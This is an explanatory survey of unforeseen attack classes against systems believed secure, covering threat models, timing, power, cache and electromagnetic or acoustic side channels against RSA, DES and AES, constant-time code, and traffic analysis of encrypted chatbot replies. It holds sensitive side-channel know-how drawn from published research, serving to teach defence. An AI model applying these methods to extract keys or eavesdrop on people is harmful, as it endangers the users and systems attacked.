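# Unforeseen attack classes against systems believed secure

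## Threat models, attack classes and the systems attacked

In computer security, an attack class is a family of attacks that share one mechanism. Most new attacks belong to a class that defenders already know and plan for. Occasionally, someone finds a mechanism that designers never considered, and many products that experts had judged secure turn out to be vulnerable. This has happened several times since the 1940s. Engineers have found that attackers can recover secrets from the time a machine takes, the power it draws, and the radio waves and sounds it emits, and that an error in the right place in a calculation can reveal a cryptographic key. A program can flip bits in memory that does not belong to it by reading its own memory very frequently (Rowhammer). Processors leak data through work that they start and then discard (Meltdown and Spectre). A compiler, which translates source code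 into machine instructions, can contain a backdoor that reading the source code will not reveal.

The record also bears on a wider argument about how far anyone can trust a defence against an adversary much more inventive than its designers, such as a superintelligent AI. To be useful in that argument, an account of a past failure must include what the designers missed and why competent people missed it.

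### Threat models

Designers cannot defend a system against everything, so they begin by deciding what sort of attacker they have in mind. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a manual for people who write Internet standards, define a threat model as the capabilities that designers assume an attacker to have: information, computing capability and control of the system. The model should name the threats that worry the designers, and it should also rule some threats out of scope. That may sound like an evasion, but the same manual points out that nearly every system falls to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. A claim of security with no boundary around it is simply false. (In what follows the term also takes in what the attacker wants, and it includes lists that nobody ever wrote down.)

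In the manual's model of the Internet, the attacker has almost complete control of the wires and can read, delete, alter or forge any packet. The model assumes that the computers at either end are uncompromised, because protecting anyone once their computer is compromised is extraordinarily difficult. This assumption is reasonable, but Farrell (2019) revisited it in a draft for the same standards community.

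Many threat models are never written down. In *DNS Threat Analysis*, Atkins and Austein (2004) looked back on a decade of work on DNSSEC, the security extension to the system that translates Internet names into addresses. The design team had agreed on the services it wanted, such as proof of where data came from, but no one had specified in detail which attacks those services were meant to stop. A gap in such a model is hard to find because there is no list of attacks to check.

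Even a written list of threats tends to follow the attacks. Barnes, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, began with an idealized eavesdropper who only listens, then expanded the eavesdropper's capabilities based on attacks that were already known. "Unforeseen" here therefore means outside the threat model that the designers used, though somebody else may well have described the attack years before.

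### A correct program that leaks

Suppose a door lock has a four-digit PIN. Its program compares the typed digits with the stored ones from left to right, then stops and refuses entry at the first wrong digit. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so the designer assumes an attacker will need up to 10,000 guesses.

An attacker with an accurate clock can find the PIN one digit at a time. If the PIN is 7294, the guesses 0000, 1000 and so on up to 6000 each fail after one comparison. The guess 7000 fails after two, and from the slightly longer delay the attacker learns that the first digit is 7. The guess 7100 takes as long as 7000, but 7200 takes longer, so the second digit is 2. Continuing this way, the attacker opens the lock on the 23rd guess. With ten candidates for each of four positions, no PIN takes more than 40 guesses to find.

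A longer PIN hardly helps against an attacker who can time how long the system takes to check a guess, because timing lets them solve each digit separately. An eight-digit PIN has 100 million possible combinations, but this attacker needs at most 80 guesses. Each extra digit adds at most ten more guesses, even though it multiplies the number of combinations by ten.

The program contains no mistake in the usual sense. It admits everyone who has the right PIN and nobody else, and that is its whole specification. A tester could try all 10,000 PINs and find nothing wrong. The specification omits time, and the secret leaves through the omission. (The repair is easy once somebody has thought of the clock: compare all four digits on every attempt.)

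A real system failed in almost this way in the 1970s. Tenex, an operating system that many users shared, checked passwords with a loop that stopped at the first wrong character. Its designers had anticipated guessing and added a three-second delay after each wrong password. Lampson (1983), in *Hints for Computer System Design*, explains how an attacker could get round this defence without using a clock. Tenex divided memory into pages, and it notified a user's program whenever something tried to access a page that did not exist. The attacker placed the guess so that its first character was the last one on a page, with no page after it. If the first character was wrong, the loop stopped there and Tenex reported a bad password. If it was right, the loop tried to read the next character from the missing page, and Tenex reported the missing page instead. The attacker then shifted the guess by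 one character to test the next one.

With 128 possible characters, Lampson calculates that the attack finds a password of *n* characters in an average of 64*n* tries, compared with 128^*n*/2 for plain guessing. For eight characters, the attack takes 512 tries, or about 26 minutes with the three-second delay, while plain guessing at the same pace would take more than three billion years.

Lampson argues that the designers missed the flaw because each feature looked innocent: the notice about missing pages, the rule that system calls behave like ordinary instructions, and the practice of passing a password by its location in memory. Together they made an interface with more possible outcomes than anyone had in mind when writing the password check.

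### Why designers leave things out

Engineers cannot work without abstractions, which are simplified descriptions that leave out details such as timing. The most important abstraction in computing is the instruction set, the list of operations that a processor offers to programs. According to *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019), manufacturers since IBM's System/360 in 1964 have defined a correct processor by what its instructions do, regardless of how long they take. This definition lets the same program run on a cheap, slow machine and an expensive, fast one, and it lets engineers speed up the hardware without breaking software.

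In *Technical Perspective*, a short introduction to a paper on Spectre, Mark Hill distinguishes mathematical abstractions, which can be perfect, from abstractions of physical things, which are only ever approximations. A theorem about matrices, for example, holds for every array of numbers. Processors across the industry can match their instruction sets exactly and still leak information through timing, as the PIN lock does, because the hardware below the instruction set exists to change how long operations take.

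A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that unintentionally reveals something about its secrets. The *side channel* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both a program's behaviour, such as its running time or memory use, and indirect hardware effects, such as changes in power consumption. The Tenex trick fits that definition, although its signal was a message the system sent on purpose. Hill and colleagues also class it as an early side channel. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions.

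### A new class is more than a new bug

A new attack class is a mechanism that may work against many products, including ones that contain no mistake, whereas a bug is a mistake in a particular product and can be removed by fixing that product. Replay, which Rescorla and Korver treat as a pattern that attackers can adapt to any protocol, is a simple example. An attacker records an encrypted order to buy shares and sends it again, and the purchase goes through twice, even though the attacker cannot read the order. Similarly, Atkins and Austein found that most threats to the Domain Name System were instances of more general problems, and only a few were peculiar to it.

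The same discovery can look like a single bug or a new attack class, depending on how broadly the finder thinks. Lampson calls the Tenex flaw an "obscure and amusing bug", and it was easy enough to fix in Tenex. But other systems can also make comparisons that stop early and let an outsider detect how far they got. Anyone who recognized this general mechanism would have had reason to inspect every password check and every cipher in use.

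Hill and colleagues describe three steps that Spectre's variants share: the attacker prepares some hidden state inside the processor, makes the victim's secret alter that state, then recovers the secret by timing. Researchers published three variants in January 2018, counting Meltdown, and the number had reached a dozen by October. Processors from Intel, AMD, IBM and Arm were susceptible. No single patch could stop them all, because each variant carried out these steps using a different piece of hardware.

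### RSA signatures, with a small key

Several of the attacks were first worked out against RSA, the public-key system that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman introduced in 1977. An RSA signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

The signer picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get the modulus *N*. The signer publishes *N* together with a public exponent *e*, and keeps secret a private exponent *d*, chosen so that *e* × *d* leaves remainder 1 on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). To sign a message *M*, itself a number smaller than *N*, the signer computes

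*S* = *M*^*d* mod *N*,

where "mod *N*" means the remainder on division by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by computing *S*^*e* mod *N* and seeing whether *M* comes back. (Real systems first condense and pad the message, which makes no difference here.)

A toy RSA key with *p* = 11 and *q* = 13 has *N* = 143 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 120. The exponents *e* = 7 and *d* = 103 work because 7 × 103 = 721 = 6 × 120 + 1. The signature on the message 2 is 2^103 mod 143 = 63, and the check gives 63^7 mod 143 = 2.

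Anybody can factor 143, and whoever factors *N* can compute *d*. For the 309-digit modulus that was typical in 1999, nobody knew how to do it. Boneh (1999), in *Twenty Years of Attacks on the RSA Cryptosystem*, surveyed the attempts on RSA up to then and judged that none was devastating; mostly they illustrated the dangers of using it improperly. He sorted them into four categories, and one of these, Boneh's "attacks on the implementation", is the one that matters for side channels and faults. It concerns how a device carries out the computation, which the equations above do not describe at all. (Reduction proofs, which tie the security of a scheme to a hard mathematical problem, work at the level of the equations too.)

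A device could compute 2^103 by multiplying by 2 about a hundred times, but real exponents have hundreds of digits, so devices use repeated squaring. They write the exponent *d* in binary, which for 103 is 1100111, and go through the bits from the left. At every bit after the first, they square the running result, and if the bit is 1, they also multiply by the message, here 2.

| Bit of *d* | After squaring (mod 143) | After multiplying by 2 (mod 143) |
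|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 64 | no multiplication |
| 0 | 92 | no multiplication |
| 1 | 27 | 54 |
| 1 | 56 | 112 |
| 1 | 103 | 63 |

(The 103 in the last row is a coincidence.) This takes ten operations instead of 102. But the device multiplies only where the secret exponent *d* has a 1, so anyone who could follow the sequence of squarings and multiplications could read *d* from it.

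Checking a signature is fast because the public exponent can be small. Boneh counts 17 multiplications for the usual choice, 65,537, against roughly 1,000 for a random exponent. The private exponent *d* can't be small in the same way, because an attack by Michael Wiener, which Boneh recounts, recovers *d* when it is too small. Signing is therefore slow, and the device that holds the secret may be a smartcard with a weak processor.

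A popular shortcut therefore uses the primes *p* and *q*, which the signer knows, to do the work modulo each prime separately, with smaller numbers and shorter exponents. In the toy key, the exponent 103 shrinks to 3 for the prime 11 (the remainder on division by 10) and to 7 for the prime 13 (the remainder on division by 12). The two half-results are 2^3 mod 11 = 8 and 2^7 mod 13 = 11. By the Chinese remainder theorem, exactly one number from 0 to 142 leaves remainder 8 on division by 11 and remainder 11 on division by 13. That number is 63, the same signature as before. At real sizes, with ordinary long multiplication, the two half-size computations together take about a quarter as much computation as the full one. Moriarty, Kaliski and colleagues (2016) provide a form of private key for this purpose in *PKCS #1*, the RSA specification, and credit Quisquater and Couvreur with noticing the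 benefit. The shortcut gives the right signature only if both half-results are correct, which is easy to take for granted on a working chip.

### Three ways for the designer's model to fail

A longer key defends against an attacker with more computing power. Most of the attacks covered here instead give the attacker more information or control than the designers assumed.

The attacker may observe something that the model omitted. The PIN lock fails this way when somebody times its responses, as does RSA when somebody can tell a squaring from a multiplication. This class includes timing and power analysis, as well as attacks that use electromagnetic or acoustic emissions. It also includes Meltdown and Spectre, in which the attacker detects traces that a discarded computation leaves in the processor's cache, a small fast memory for recently used data.

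An attacker may also disturb something assumed fixed in the threat model. Suppose an electronic lock's program is perfect, takes the same time for every guess and leaks nothing. If a brief dip in the supply voltage makes the chip skip the instruction that refuses entry, the door still opens. Fault injection against RSA similarly disturbs a computation. Rowhammer disturbs storage. Programs rely on each bit in DRAM, a computer's main memory, keeping its value until something writes to it, but the right pattern of reads can change it.

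Finally, an attacker can corrupt something that the designers trusted. The clearest example is a compiler backdoor. The lock's source code and hardware may both be flawless, but the compiler secretly adds a second PIN when it translates the code. Observation and disturbance exploit a machine's physical behavior, whereas a machine with a compiler backdoor correctly executes instructions that the programmer didn't write.

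The classes overlap somewhat. In Spectre, as Hill and colleagues describe it, the attacker first trains the processor to guess wrongly and then measures timing, so the attack involves some steering as well as observation. It still fits best under observation, because the steering uses only operations that any program may perform, and the secret leaks through a timing effect that the instruction set does not describe.

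## Timing and power analysis of cryptography

An outsider cannot normally watch an RSA device square and multiply, but can time the whole calculation. Paul Kocher, an American cryptographer, found that someone who times the calculation for enough messages can work out every bit of the secret exponent, not just how many 1s it contains. He made the attack public in December 1995 in a mailing-list message, *Announce* (1995), with a preliminary draft, because products already in use were at risk. The finished paper followed in 1996.

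### Kocher's timing attack

Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* describes an attack that works because multiplying some large numbers takes slightly longer than multiplying others. The attacker knows how the device's software works and records many messages and how long the device took to process each.

The toy key's secret exponent is 1100111 in binary. Suppose the attacker knows the first two bits, 11, and wants to find the third. For the message 2, the running result is 8, and the next squaring makes it 64. The device then multiplies 64 by 2 if the third bit is 1, and skips that multiplication if it is 0. The attacker repeats this calculation for every recorded message to predict how long the multiplication would take for that message, if it happened.

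For a few messages, the predicted multiplication time will be unusually long. If the device was also slow overall on those messages, it probably did the multiplication, and the bit is 1. If its total times were typical, the bit is 0. The attacker then uses the same recordings to work out the fourth bit.

In practice the differences are small, so Kocher compares variances, which measure how widely the times scatter. The total time is *T* = *e* + *t*₁ + … + *t*_w, where each *t* is the time for one of *w* steps and *e* is measurement error. Subtracting a correct prediction for one step removes that step's share of the scatter. Subtracting a wrong prediction amounts to adding an unrelated random number, which increases the scatter. If the attacker has guessed *b* steps and only the first *c* guesses are right, the expected variance is

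Var(*e*) + (*w* + *b* − 2*c*) × Var(*t*).

(The paper prints *w* − *b* + 2*c*, an error that its next formula corrects.) With 128 steps and negligible measurement error, a correct first guess leaves 127 units of variance and a wrong one leaves 129. The difference is under 2%, so the attack needs many timings. The attacker can also detect a wrong guess later, because every subsequent prediction starts from the wrong intermediate result and stops matching the measurements. The attacker can then go back and change the guess.

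Kocher tested the attack on a 120 MHz Pentium computer running RSAREF, a toolkit from RSA Laboratories. One multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds. He predicted that, given 250 timings of a calculation with a 256-bit exponent, the variance test would rank a correct step above an incorrect one 84% of the time. It did so in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%. The number of timings needed grows only in proportion to the length of the exponent, so a longer key adds little protection.

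Random delays do not help much either. In Kocher's example, an attacker needs 1,000 timings when their natural standard deviation is 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second raises that to about 10 million, but also slows operations by several seconds.

### A server's key, taken over a network

For some years the usual view was that timing attacks threatened smartcards and similar devices but not web servers, where the activity of many simultaneous processes should hide tiny differences in decryption time. OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for encrypted web connections, also did its RSA calculations modulo each secret prime separately. Kocher's original method fails against such calculations because an attacker who doesn't know the primes can't reproduce the intermediate results.

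In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh looked for the smaller prime, *q*, instead of the exponent. OpenSSL took remainders using Peter Montgomery's fast method, which sometimes needs an extra subtraction at the end. For an input *g*, the probability of that subtraction is proportional to *g* mod *q*, so it rises as *g* approaches *q* from below and drops sharply once *g* passes it. In the toy key, where *q* is 11, an input of 10 leaves remainder 10 and often triggers the subtraction, while 12 leaves remainder 1 and seldom does.

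This allows a binary search. When the attacker knows the leading bits of *q*, they send the server two numbers that begin with those bits, followed by a 0 in one and a 1 in the other, then all zeros. If the decryption times differ a lot, *q* lies between the two numbers and its next bit is 0; otherwise it is 1. A second shortcut in OpenSSL's multiplication pushed the times in the opposite direction, so the attacker uses only the size of the difference, not its sign. The attacker needs only the first half of the bits of *q*, because a known algebraic method recovers the rest.

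To average out the noise, Brumley and Boneh timed 400 neighbouring inputs seven times each, for both numbers and for each of 256 bits. That made 1,433,600 queries and took about two hours. They recovered a 1,024-bit key this way, and the attack also worked against a web server half a mile away, behind three routers. The server answered every query with an error, but the attacker needed only the delay. (A padding oracle, by contrast, leaks through whether the server accepts the format of a message.)

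Kocher had already described a good defence, called blinding. Before using the secret exponent, the device multiplies the input by *r*^*e*, where *r* is a fresh random number, and afterwards it divides the result by *r*. To sign the message 2 with the toy key and *r* = 3, the device computes 3^7 mod 143 = 42 and exponentiates 2 × 42 = 84, which gives 46. Dividing 46 by 3 modulo 143 gives 63, the usual signature. The attacker can't predict the device's timings without knowing that it worked on 84.

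Blinding reduces speed by 2% to 10%, according to Brumley and Boneh. Seven years after Kocher's paper, common applications still left OpenSSL's blinding option off, and several other libraries had no defence at all. OpenSSL turned blinding on by default after the network attack. The threat was already well known in the research literature, but developers had left it out of their threat model because of a belief about noise that nobody had tested properly.

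### Power analysis

A timing is one number per operation. A recording of a chip's power consumption, called a trace, can contain thousands. Kocher (1998), in *Differential Power Analysis*, a short mailing-list message, announced three related attacks of this kind, and a paper with the same title followed in 1999. In it, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun put a small resistor in the chip's power supply and measured the voltage across it. Equipment that could sample this 20 million times a second cost less than $400. (Switching transistors also give off radio waves, which can reveal keys in much the same way.)

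Simple power analysis means reading a power trace more or less directly. In a trace from a smartcard running DES, the US government's standard cipher since 1977, the sixteen rounds are visible to the naked eye. A closer view shows whether the processor took a particular jump in its program. One trace can reveal the entire exponent used by an RSA device if its squarings and multiplications look different from each other.

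Blinding the message doesn't prevent this, since the sequence of operations stays the same. Kocher had also suggested adding a random multiple of (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) to the exponent each time, so that its bits keep changing. That stops an attacker from averaging over many traces, but an attacker who can read one complete trace gets an exponent that works just as well as the original. In the toy key, the exponent 223 (103 + 120) produces the same signatures as 103. The better remedy is to write the program so that its sequence of operations never depends on a secret.

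Differential power analysis works even then, because a chip draws slightly different amounts of current when it handles a 0 and a 1. The effect is usually too small to see in a single trace. In the last round of DES, six bits of the key, together with the known ciphertext, determine the value of one particular bit inside the chip. The attacker guesses the six bits, calculates that internal bit for every recorded encryption, and sorts the traces into two piles according to the result. Then, for each moment *j* in the trace, the attacker computes

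Δ[*j*] = (average power at *j* when the predicted bit is 1) − (average power at *j* when it is 0).

If the guess is wrong, the predicted bit matches the real one only about half the time, so both piles contain much the same mixture and Δ stays close to zero. If the guess is right, everything unrelated to the bit averages out and Δ spikes wherever the chip handled the bit. Each of the round's eight groups of six key bits has 64 possible values, so the attacker tests 512 guesses instead of 2^48, then finds the remaining eight bits of the key by trial.

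Suppose the bit changes the current by one unit and the noise has a standard deviation of σ units. With *N* traces split evenly, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*. If the noise is ten times the signal, 100 traces give a standard error of 2, which is too large for the signal to be visible. With 6,400 traces, the standard error falls to 0.25, and the signal is four times as large. Chance produces a deviation of that size about once in 16,000 comparisons. An attacker who checks 64 guesses at thousands of moments will therefore see some false spikes, but each group of six key bits affects four output bits, and a correct guess should produce spikes for all four.

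Kocher and colleagues measured an effect of about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that moment. It was visible with 1,000 traces and very clear with 10,000. They report extracting keys from almost 50 different products. They explain that designers were so exposed because the people who design ciphers, write software and build chips often don't review one another's work, which leaves each group's assumptions about the other layers unchecked. Some vulnerable products had passed security reviews because the reviewers analysed the traces too crudely.

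Shielding a chip or adding noise makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the signal. Halving the signal quadruples the number of traces the attacker needs. With masking, the device splits each secret bit *b* into two shares, a random bit *r* and the bit *b* XOR *r*, which is 1 when *b* and *r* differ, and works on them separately. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the value of *b*, so sorting the traces by *b* produces no spike at any single moment, however many traces there are.

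The power drawn at the two moments, taken together, still depends on *b*. High-order power analysis, which Kocher and colleagues had mentioned in the 1999 paper, combines several samples from the same trace. An attacker can, for instance, multiply the deviations from the average at the two moments when the chip handles the shares. With noise ten times the signal, the same four-standard-error result takes about 2.6 million traces instead of 6,400. With noise equal to the signal, it takes about 400 instead of 64. Masking therefore protects a noisy chip far better than a quiet one. It also depends on the hardware keeping the shares apart. If one share overwrites the other in a register, the power drawn can depend on both, and the simpler attack may work again.

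### Caches and the addresses a program uses

A processor can read its fastest cache in about 0.3 nanoseconds, but fetching data from main memory can delay a program by 50 to 150 nanoseconds (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009, *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*). The time a read takes therefore shows whether the data was already in the cache (a hit) or not (a miss). Programs on the same processor share the cache. The operating system stops one program from reading another's data, but it doesn't hide which parts of the cache the other program has used.

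This mattered a great deal for AES, the cipher NIST selected to replace DES. Fast AES software looks up values in tables of 256 entries, and in the first round the position in the table is a byte of the message XORed with a byte of the key. Caches load memory in blocks, typically of 16 table entries, so an observer who detects which block was loaded can learn the first four bits of the position. If the message byte begins with 0011 and the program used block 1001, the key byte begins with 1010.

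A complete encryption reads each of the main tables 36 times, so it touches most of the blocks. But a given block stays unused about 10% of the time, and each time the attacker can rule out any key byte value that would have required it. After enough encryptions, only the right candidates remain. Lookups in the second round then supply the missing bits.

Tromer and colleagues used a method called Prime+Probe to find out which blocks of memory a program had used. The attacker fills the cache with their own data, lets the victim encrypt something, and then times how long it takes to read that data back. Reads are slow where the victim's data pushed the attacker's out. The researchers recovered the full key from the disk encryption built into Linux with 800 writes to a file, 65 milliseconds of measurement, and three seconds of analysis. The attacker needed only ordinary permission to write to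 a file on the disk.

Osvik, Shamir and Tromer first published the attack in 2006. Independently, Bernstein's *Cache-timing attacks* (2005) reported extracting a complete AES key from a network server using only the total encryption time. His method needed reference timings from an identical machine with a known key. *AES cache timing attack*, a 2005 mailing-list post, pointed out that the server was also somewhat artificial because it reported its own encryption time. Tromer and colleagues ran Bernstein's code against Linux disk encryption for ten hours without getting any signal. Attacks using timing alone soon became more effective. *Cache-Collision Timing Attacks Against AES* (2006) exploited the fact that encryption runs slightly faster when two lookups land in the same cache block, and under the best conditions recovered a key from 8,192 (2^13) timings.

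The designers of AES had considered timing attacks. In *AES timing variability at a glance*, Bernstein complains that both they and NIST's selectors wrongly claimed it was easy to make the table lookups run in constant time. Kocher's 1996 paper had already listed cache hits among the causes of uneven timing and named DES and other table-based ciphers as possible targets. So the cache attack was unforeseen only in the sense that it lay outside the model used to choose AES, though apparently nobody had worked out how much these timing differences would reveal.

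By 2011 Gullasch, Bangerter and Krenn could recover an AES key almost in real time without knowing the message. Flush+Reload, which Yuval Yarom and Katrina Falkner published in 2014, made the measurement more precise. It works when attacker and victim share memory, such as a common software library. The attacker removes one block of this memory from the cache, waits, and reads it again. A fast read means the victim used that block in the meantime. Yarom and Falkner watched the squaring and multiplication routines of GnuPG, an encryption program, and recovered on average about 97% of the bits of an RSA exponent from a single use of the key. Like simple power analysis, the attack works even if the message is blinded.

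### Constant-time code

The main software defence against all these timing attacks is constant-time code. Despite the name, its running time may vary, as long as the variation doesn't depend on a secret. The programmer never lets a secret affect which instruction runs next, which memory address the program uses, or the input to any instruction whose speed depends on that input. A lookup, for example, can read every entry in the table and keep only the one it needs.

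The programmer controls the source code, but the leak occurs in the machine that runs the compiled program. Brumley and Boneh considered performing Montgomery's extra subtraction every time and discarding the result when it wasn't needed, but they noted that a compiler might delete the subtraction because the program never uses the result. They also found that adding six instructions that do nothing changed the timing differences substantially, and that compiling OpenSSL with debugging support instead of the usual optimizations reduced the queries needed for the attack from 1.4 million to under 359,000. A developer who finds no leak in one build therefore can't assume that the next one is safe.

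Compilers can introduce timing leaks that the source code was written to avoid. This happened with Kyber, a public-key scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which NIST standardized in 2024 as ML-KEM. Its reference code avoided branching on a secret bit, but in 2024 Antoon Purnal found that some versions of the Clang compiler, under certain settings, replaced the branch-free code with an equivalent branch. He recovered a key in minutes by timing the compiled code.

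KyberSlash, which researchers reported from late 2023 onwards, arose because Kyber's code divided secret-dependent numbers by the constant 3,329. On many processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others. Compilers often replace division by a constant with multiplication, which is usually safe, but they don't do this on every platform or with every setting. Bernstein and co-authors recovered keys on two common Arm processors, within minutes using one of the two vulnerable divisions and in a few hours using the other. Many libraries had copied the flaw from the official reference code. People who knew about timing attacks had made familiar mistakes in new code, and maintainers could fix them quickly once they knew where to look.

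Hertzbleed, which Yingchen Wang and colleagues published in 2022, is more troubling than attacks that exploit a coding mistake, because the code it attacked had no such mistake. Modern processors lower their clock frequency when they would otherwise use too much power. Power use depends on the data being processed, as in differential power analysis, so the frequency can as well. A program that always takes a billion cycles will finish in 333 milliseconds at 3.0 gigahertz and in 345 milliseconds at 2.9. A remote attacker can therefore use timing to detect a difference in power use that previously had to be measured with a resistor on the power supply.

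Wang and colleagues used this leak to recover full keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, another scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The attack took days, relied on inputs that forced SIKE into unusual calculations, and would not transfer automatically to other ciphers. (A purely mathematical attack broke SIKE later the same summer.) Despite these limits, it showed that constant-time programming had wrongly assumed that the same number of cycles always takes the same amount of time. Switching off frequency scaling removes the leak but slows the processor considerably, and neither Intel nor AMD planned a general fix in the processor's internal code.

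### Encrypted chatbots and unreliable comparisons

Timing leaks can expose more than cryptographic keys. Many chatbots send their answers a few characters at a time, and encryption hides the characters but largely preserves the size and timing of each packet. In Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, an eavesdropper trains a classifier on these sizes and intervals to recognize the topic of a conversation. The researchers tested the attack on 28 language models, with questions about money laundering as the target topic. For many models, the classifier could identify 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms in a simulated stream that had 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one.

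Learning the topic of a conversation is a much weaker result than recovering a key, since the eavesdropper never sees the text. But it could endanger someone in a country that punishes people for asking particular questions. Several providers responded by adding random amounts of filler to each packet. The researchers also tested sending text in larger batches and injecting dummy packets, and found that every measure reduced the leak but none eliminated it.

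The danger of the newest attacks on processors is harder to judge than their published speeds suggest. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026) reviewed 83 papers from 2014 to 2024 that presented cache attacks and other leaks from processors' inner workings, excluding Spectre and its relatives. They found an average of 5.72 full or partial flaws per paper in how researchers had measured their attacks. Of the 52 papers for which fair comparison was relevant, 35 compared their results unfairly with earlier work, usually by comparing raw numbers from different machines. Thirty papers never tested whether the attack worked despite noise from other programs, and 41 lacked the code or documentation needed to reproduce it.

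Many of these papers still demonstrated their attacks on table-based AES or on square-and-multiply RSA, whose weaknesses developers have known about for years. Fayolle and colleagues accept such targets for showing that a leak is precise enough to be useful, but success against them does little to show whether a current, well-maintained library would be vulnerable.

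## Secrets leaked by electromagnetic and acoustic emissions

Power analysis needs a connection to the chip's power supply. But the currents it measures also radiate and make some components vibrate, so an attacker may be able to follow a computation from across the room or the street outside. Engineers use the term "emanation" for an unintended electromagnetic, acoustic or optical emission from equipment that handles secrets.

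Any conductor that carries a changing current acts as a transmitting antenna. The field depends on how fast the current changes, so a digital circuit emits a pulse when it switches between 0 and 1 and very little while it holds steady. Abrupt switching produces a wide range of frequencies. The high ones are weaker inside the circuit, but the circuit radiates them more efficiently, and the two effects can roughly cancel up to several hundred megahertz. A receiving antenna picks up a filtered copy of the signal in the machine, with some frequencies missing and others strengthened by parts that resonate, such as the power cable.

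An eavesdropper can often recover information from a filtered copy of a signal. Kuhn (2004) explains in *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* that a digital signal with sharp edges repeats the same information in several frequency bands. The eavesdropper needs only one band where the emission stands out from local radio stations.

### Reading a screen from outside the building

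Military specialists knew about emanations long before the public did and kept the details secret. In 1985, Wim van Eck, who worked for the Dutch post and telephone company, published *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, which showed that data could be reconstructed from emanations using a television set. According to the paper, people outside military circles had believed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could do this, so ordinary office machines had no protection.

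Computer screens and televisions of the time both used a cathode-ray tube, in which a beam of electrons draws the picture line by line. In a computer screen, the video signal switches the beam on and off. The display amplifies this signal from a few volts to several hundred, which usually makes it the strongest source of broadband emission in the machine. Van Eck found that each band of the emission resembles a television broadcast closely enough for a black-and-white television to show the text, with dark letters on a light background.

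The picture drifts, however, because the emission lacks the timing signals that mark where each line and frame begins. Van Eck supplied these signals with about $15 of parts. A display that draws 312 lines 50 times a second, for example, draws 15,600 lines a second. The attacker adjusts one oscillator to that rate, and a divider circuit derives the frame rate from it.

With a simple dipole antenna, van Eck got a clear picture at about 50 metres, or 10 metres if the display had a metal case. He estimated that a normal television could pick up the picture from about a kilometre away, because a directional antenna would help and the strongest emissions fell between the broadcast bands he had used. If the signal spreads freely, going from 50 metres to a kilometre takes 400 times the power, or 26 decibels. By his figures, the antenna and favourable reflections supply 13 decibels, and better tuning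 would have to supply the other 13. This is possible, since he measured resonances of up to 15 decibels, but the kilometre is his estimate for a good case, not a measured range like the 50 metres.

He also tried the attack outside the laboratory. From a car park, his team photographed text from a word processor inside the building. They also worked with the BBC in London, using a van with a ten-metre mast in broad daylight, and nobody asked what they were doing.

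Every display he tested met the proposed limits on radio interference. Those limits are meant to protect other people's reception, but an emission too weak to disrupt a television programme can still carry readable text from a screen. The Dutch radio authority had already received a clue to this, in complaints from people whose televisions were picking up information from a nearby travel agency.

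### Flat panels and light from a wall

Flat-panel displays can also leak the picture through radio emissions, though they seemed safe because they have no electron beam and work at low voltages. Kuhn found significant emissions from the 30-centimetre video cable through the hinge of a Toshiba laptop, but not from its display module. The cable carried the picture as a stream of bits, in a format its designers had chosen partly to reduce radio interference.

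Kuhn used a directional antenna made for 200 to 1,000 megahertz and a specialist receiver tuned to 350 megahertz with a 50-megahertz bandwidth. At three metres, a single frame was readable. He then moved the antenna about ten metres away, with two offices and three plasterboard walls in between, and still recovered readable text in a building with over a hundred other computers.

Averaging made this possible. The computer sends the whole picture to the screen 60 to 85 times a second, so copies of the same text add up while random noise partly cancels out. Averaging twelve frames, recorded in 160 milliseconds, cut the noise by a factor of about 3.5. The frames must line up almost perfectly, because an error of one part in ten million in the frame rate shifts the last frame by 16 nanoseconds, nearly the 20 nanoseconds this laptop took to send one pixel. Kuhn calculated the frame rate by comparing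 the first and last frames of the recording.

Light can carry the same signal. At any instant, most of the light from a cathode-ray screen comes from the spot that the beam has just hit. In *Optical Time-Domain Eavesdropping Risks of CRT Displays* (2002), Kuhn pointed a fast photosensor at a screen's light reflected from a wall. The wall scatters the image, so the sensor measures only total brightness, but the brightness changes in the order that the beam draws the pixels. After correcting for the afterglow of the screen's coating, he could read text. Background light is the main obstacle, and Kuhn estimated the range at 10 to 50 metres in near darkness, with a telescope to collect more light. Flat panels resist this attack because they update a whole row of pixels at once.

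The security researchers who heard Kuhn present the result already worried about radio leakage but had not considered light from the screen. "No one even thought about the optical issues," one of them, Fred Cohen, told a reporter, whose article was reposted on the Information Security News mailing list.

### An RSA key from the sound of a laptop

Many computers whine faintly as they work. The sound comes from coils and capacitors in the voltage regulator, the circuit that keeps the processor's supply voltage steady as its power demand changes. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) used this sound to extract complete 4,096-bit RSA keys from laptops in under an hour each.

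No microphone is fast enough to pick out the individual instructions a processor executes. An ordinary microphone records up to about 20 kilohertz, and a 2-gigahertz processor completes 100,000 cycles during one vibration at that frequency. Ultrasound microphones reach a few hundred kilohertz, and sound above that range hardly travels through air.

A microphone can, however, pick out a long stretch of similar work. An RSA decryption repeats similar multiplications for many milliseconds, which gives the sound a characteristic pitch. GnuPG, the software attacked, worked modulo one secret prime and then the other, and a listener can hear the switch when the recording is lowered to an audible pitch. Different keys also produce different sounds.

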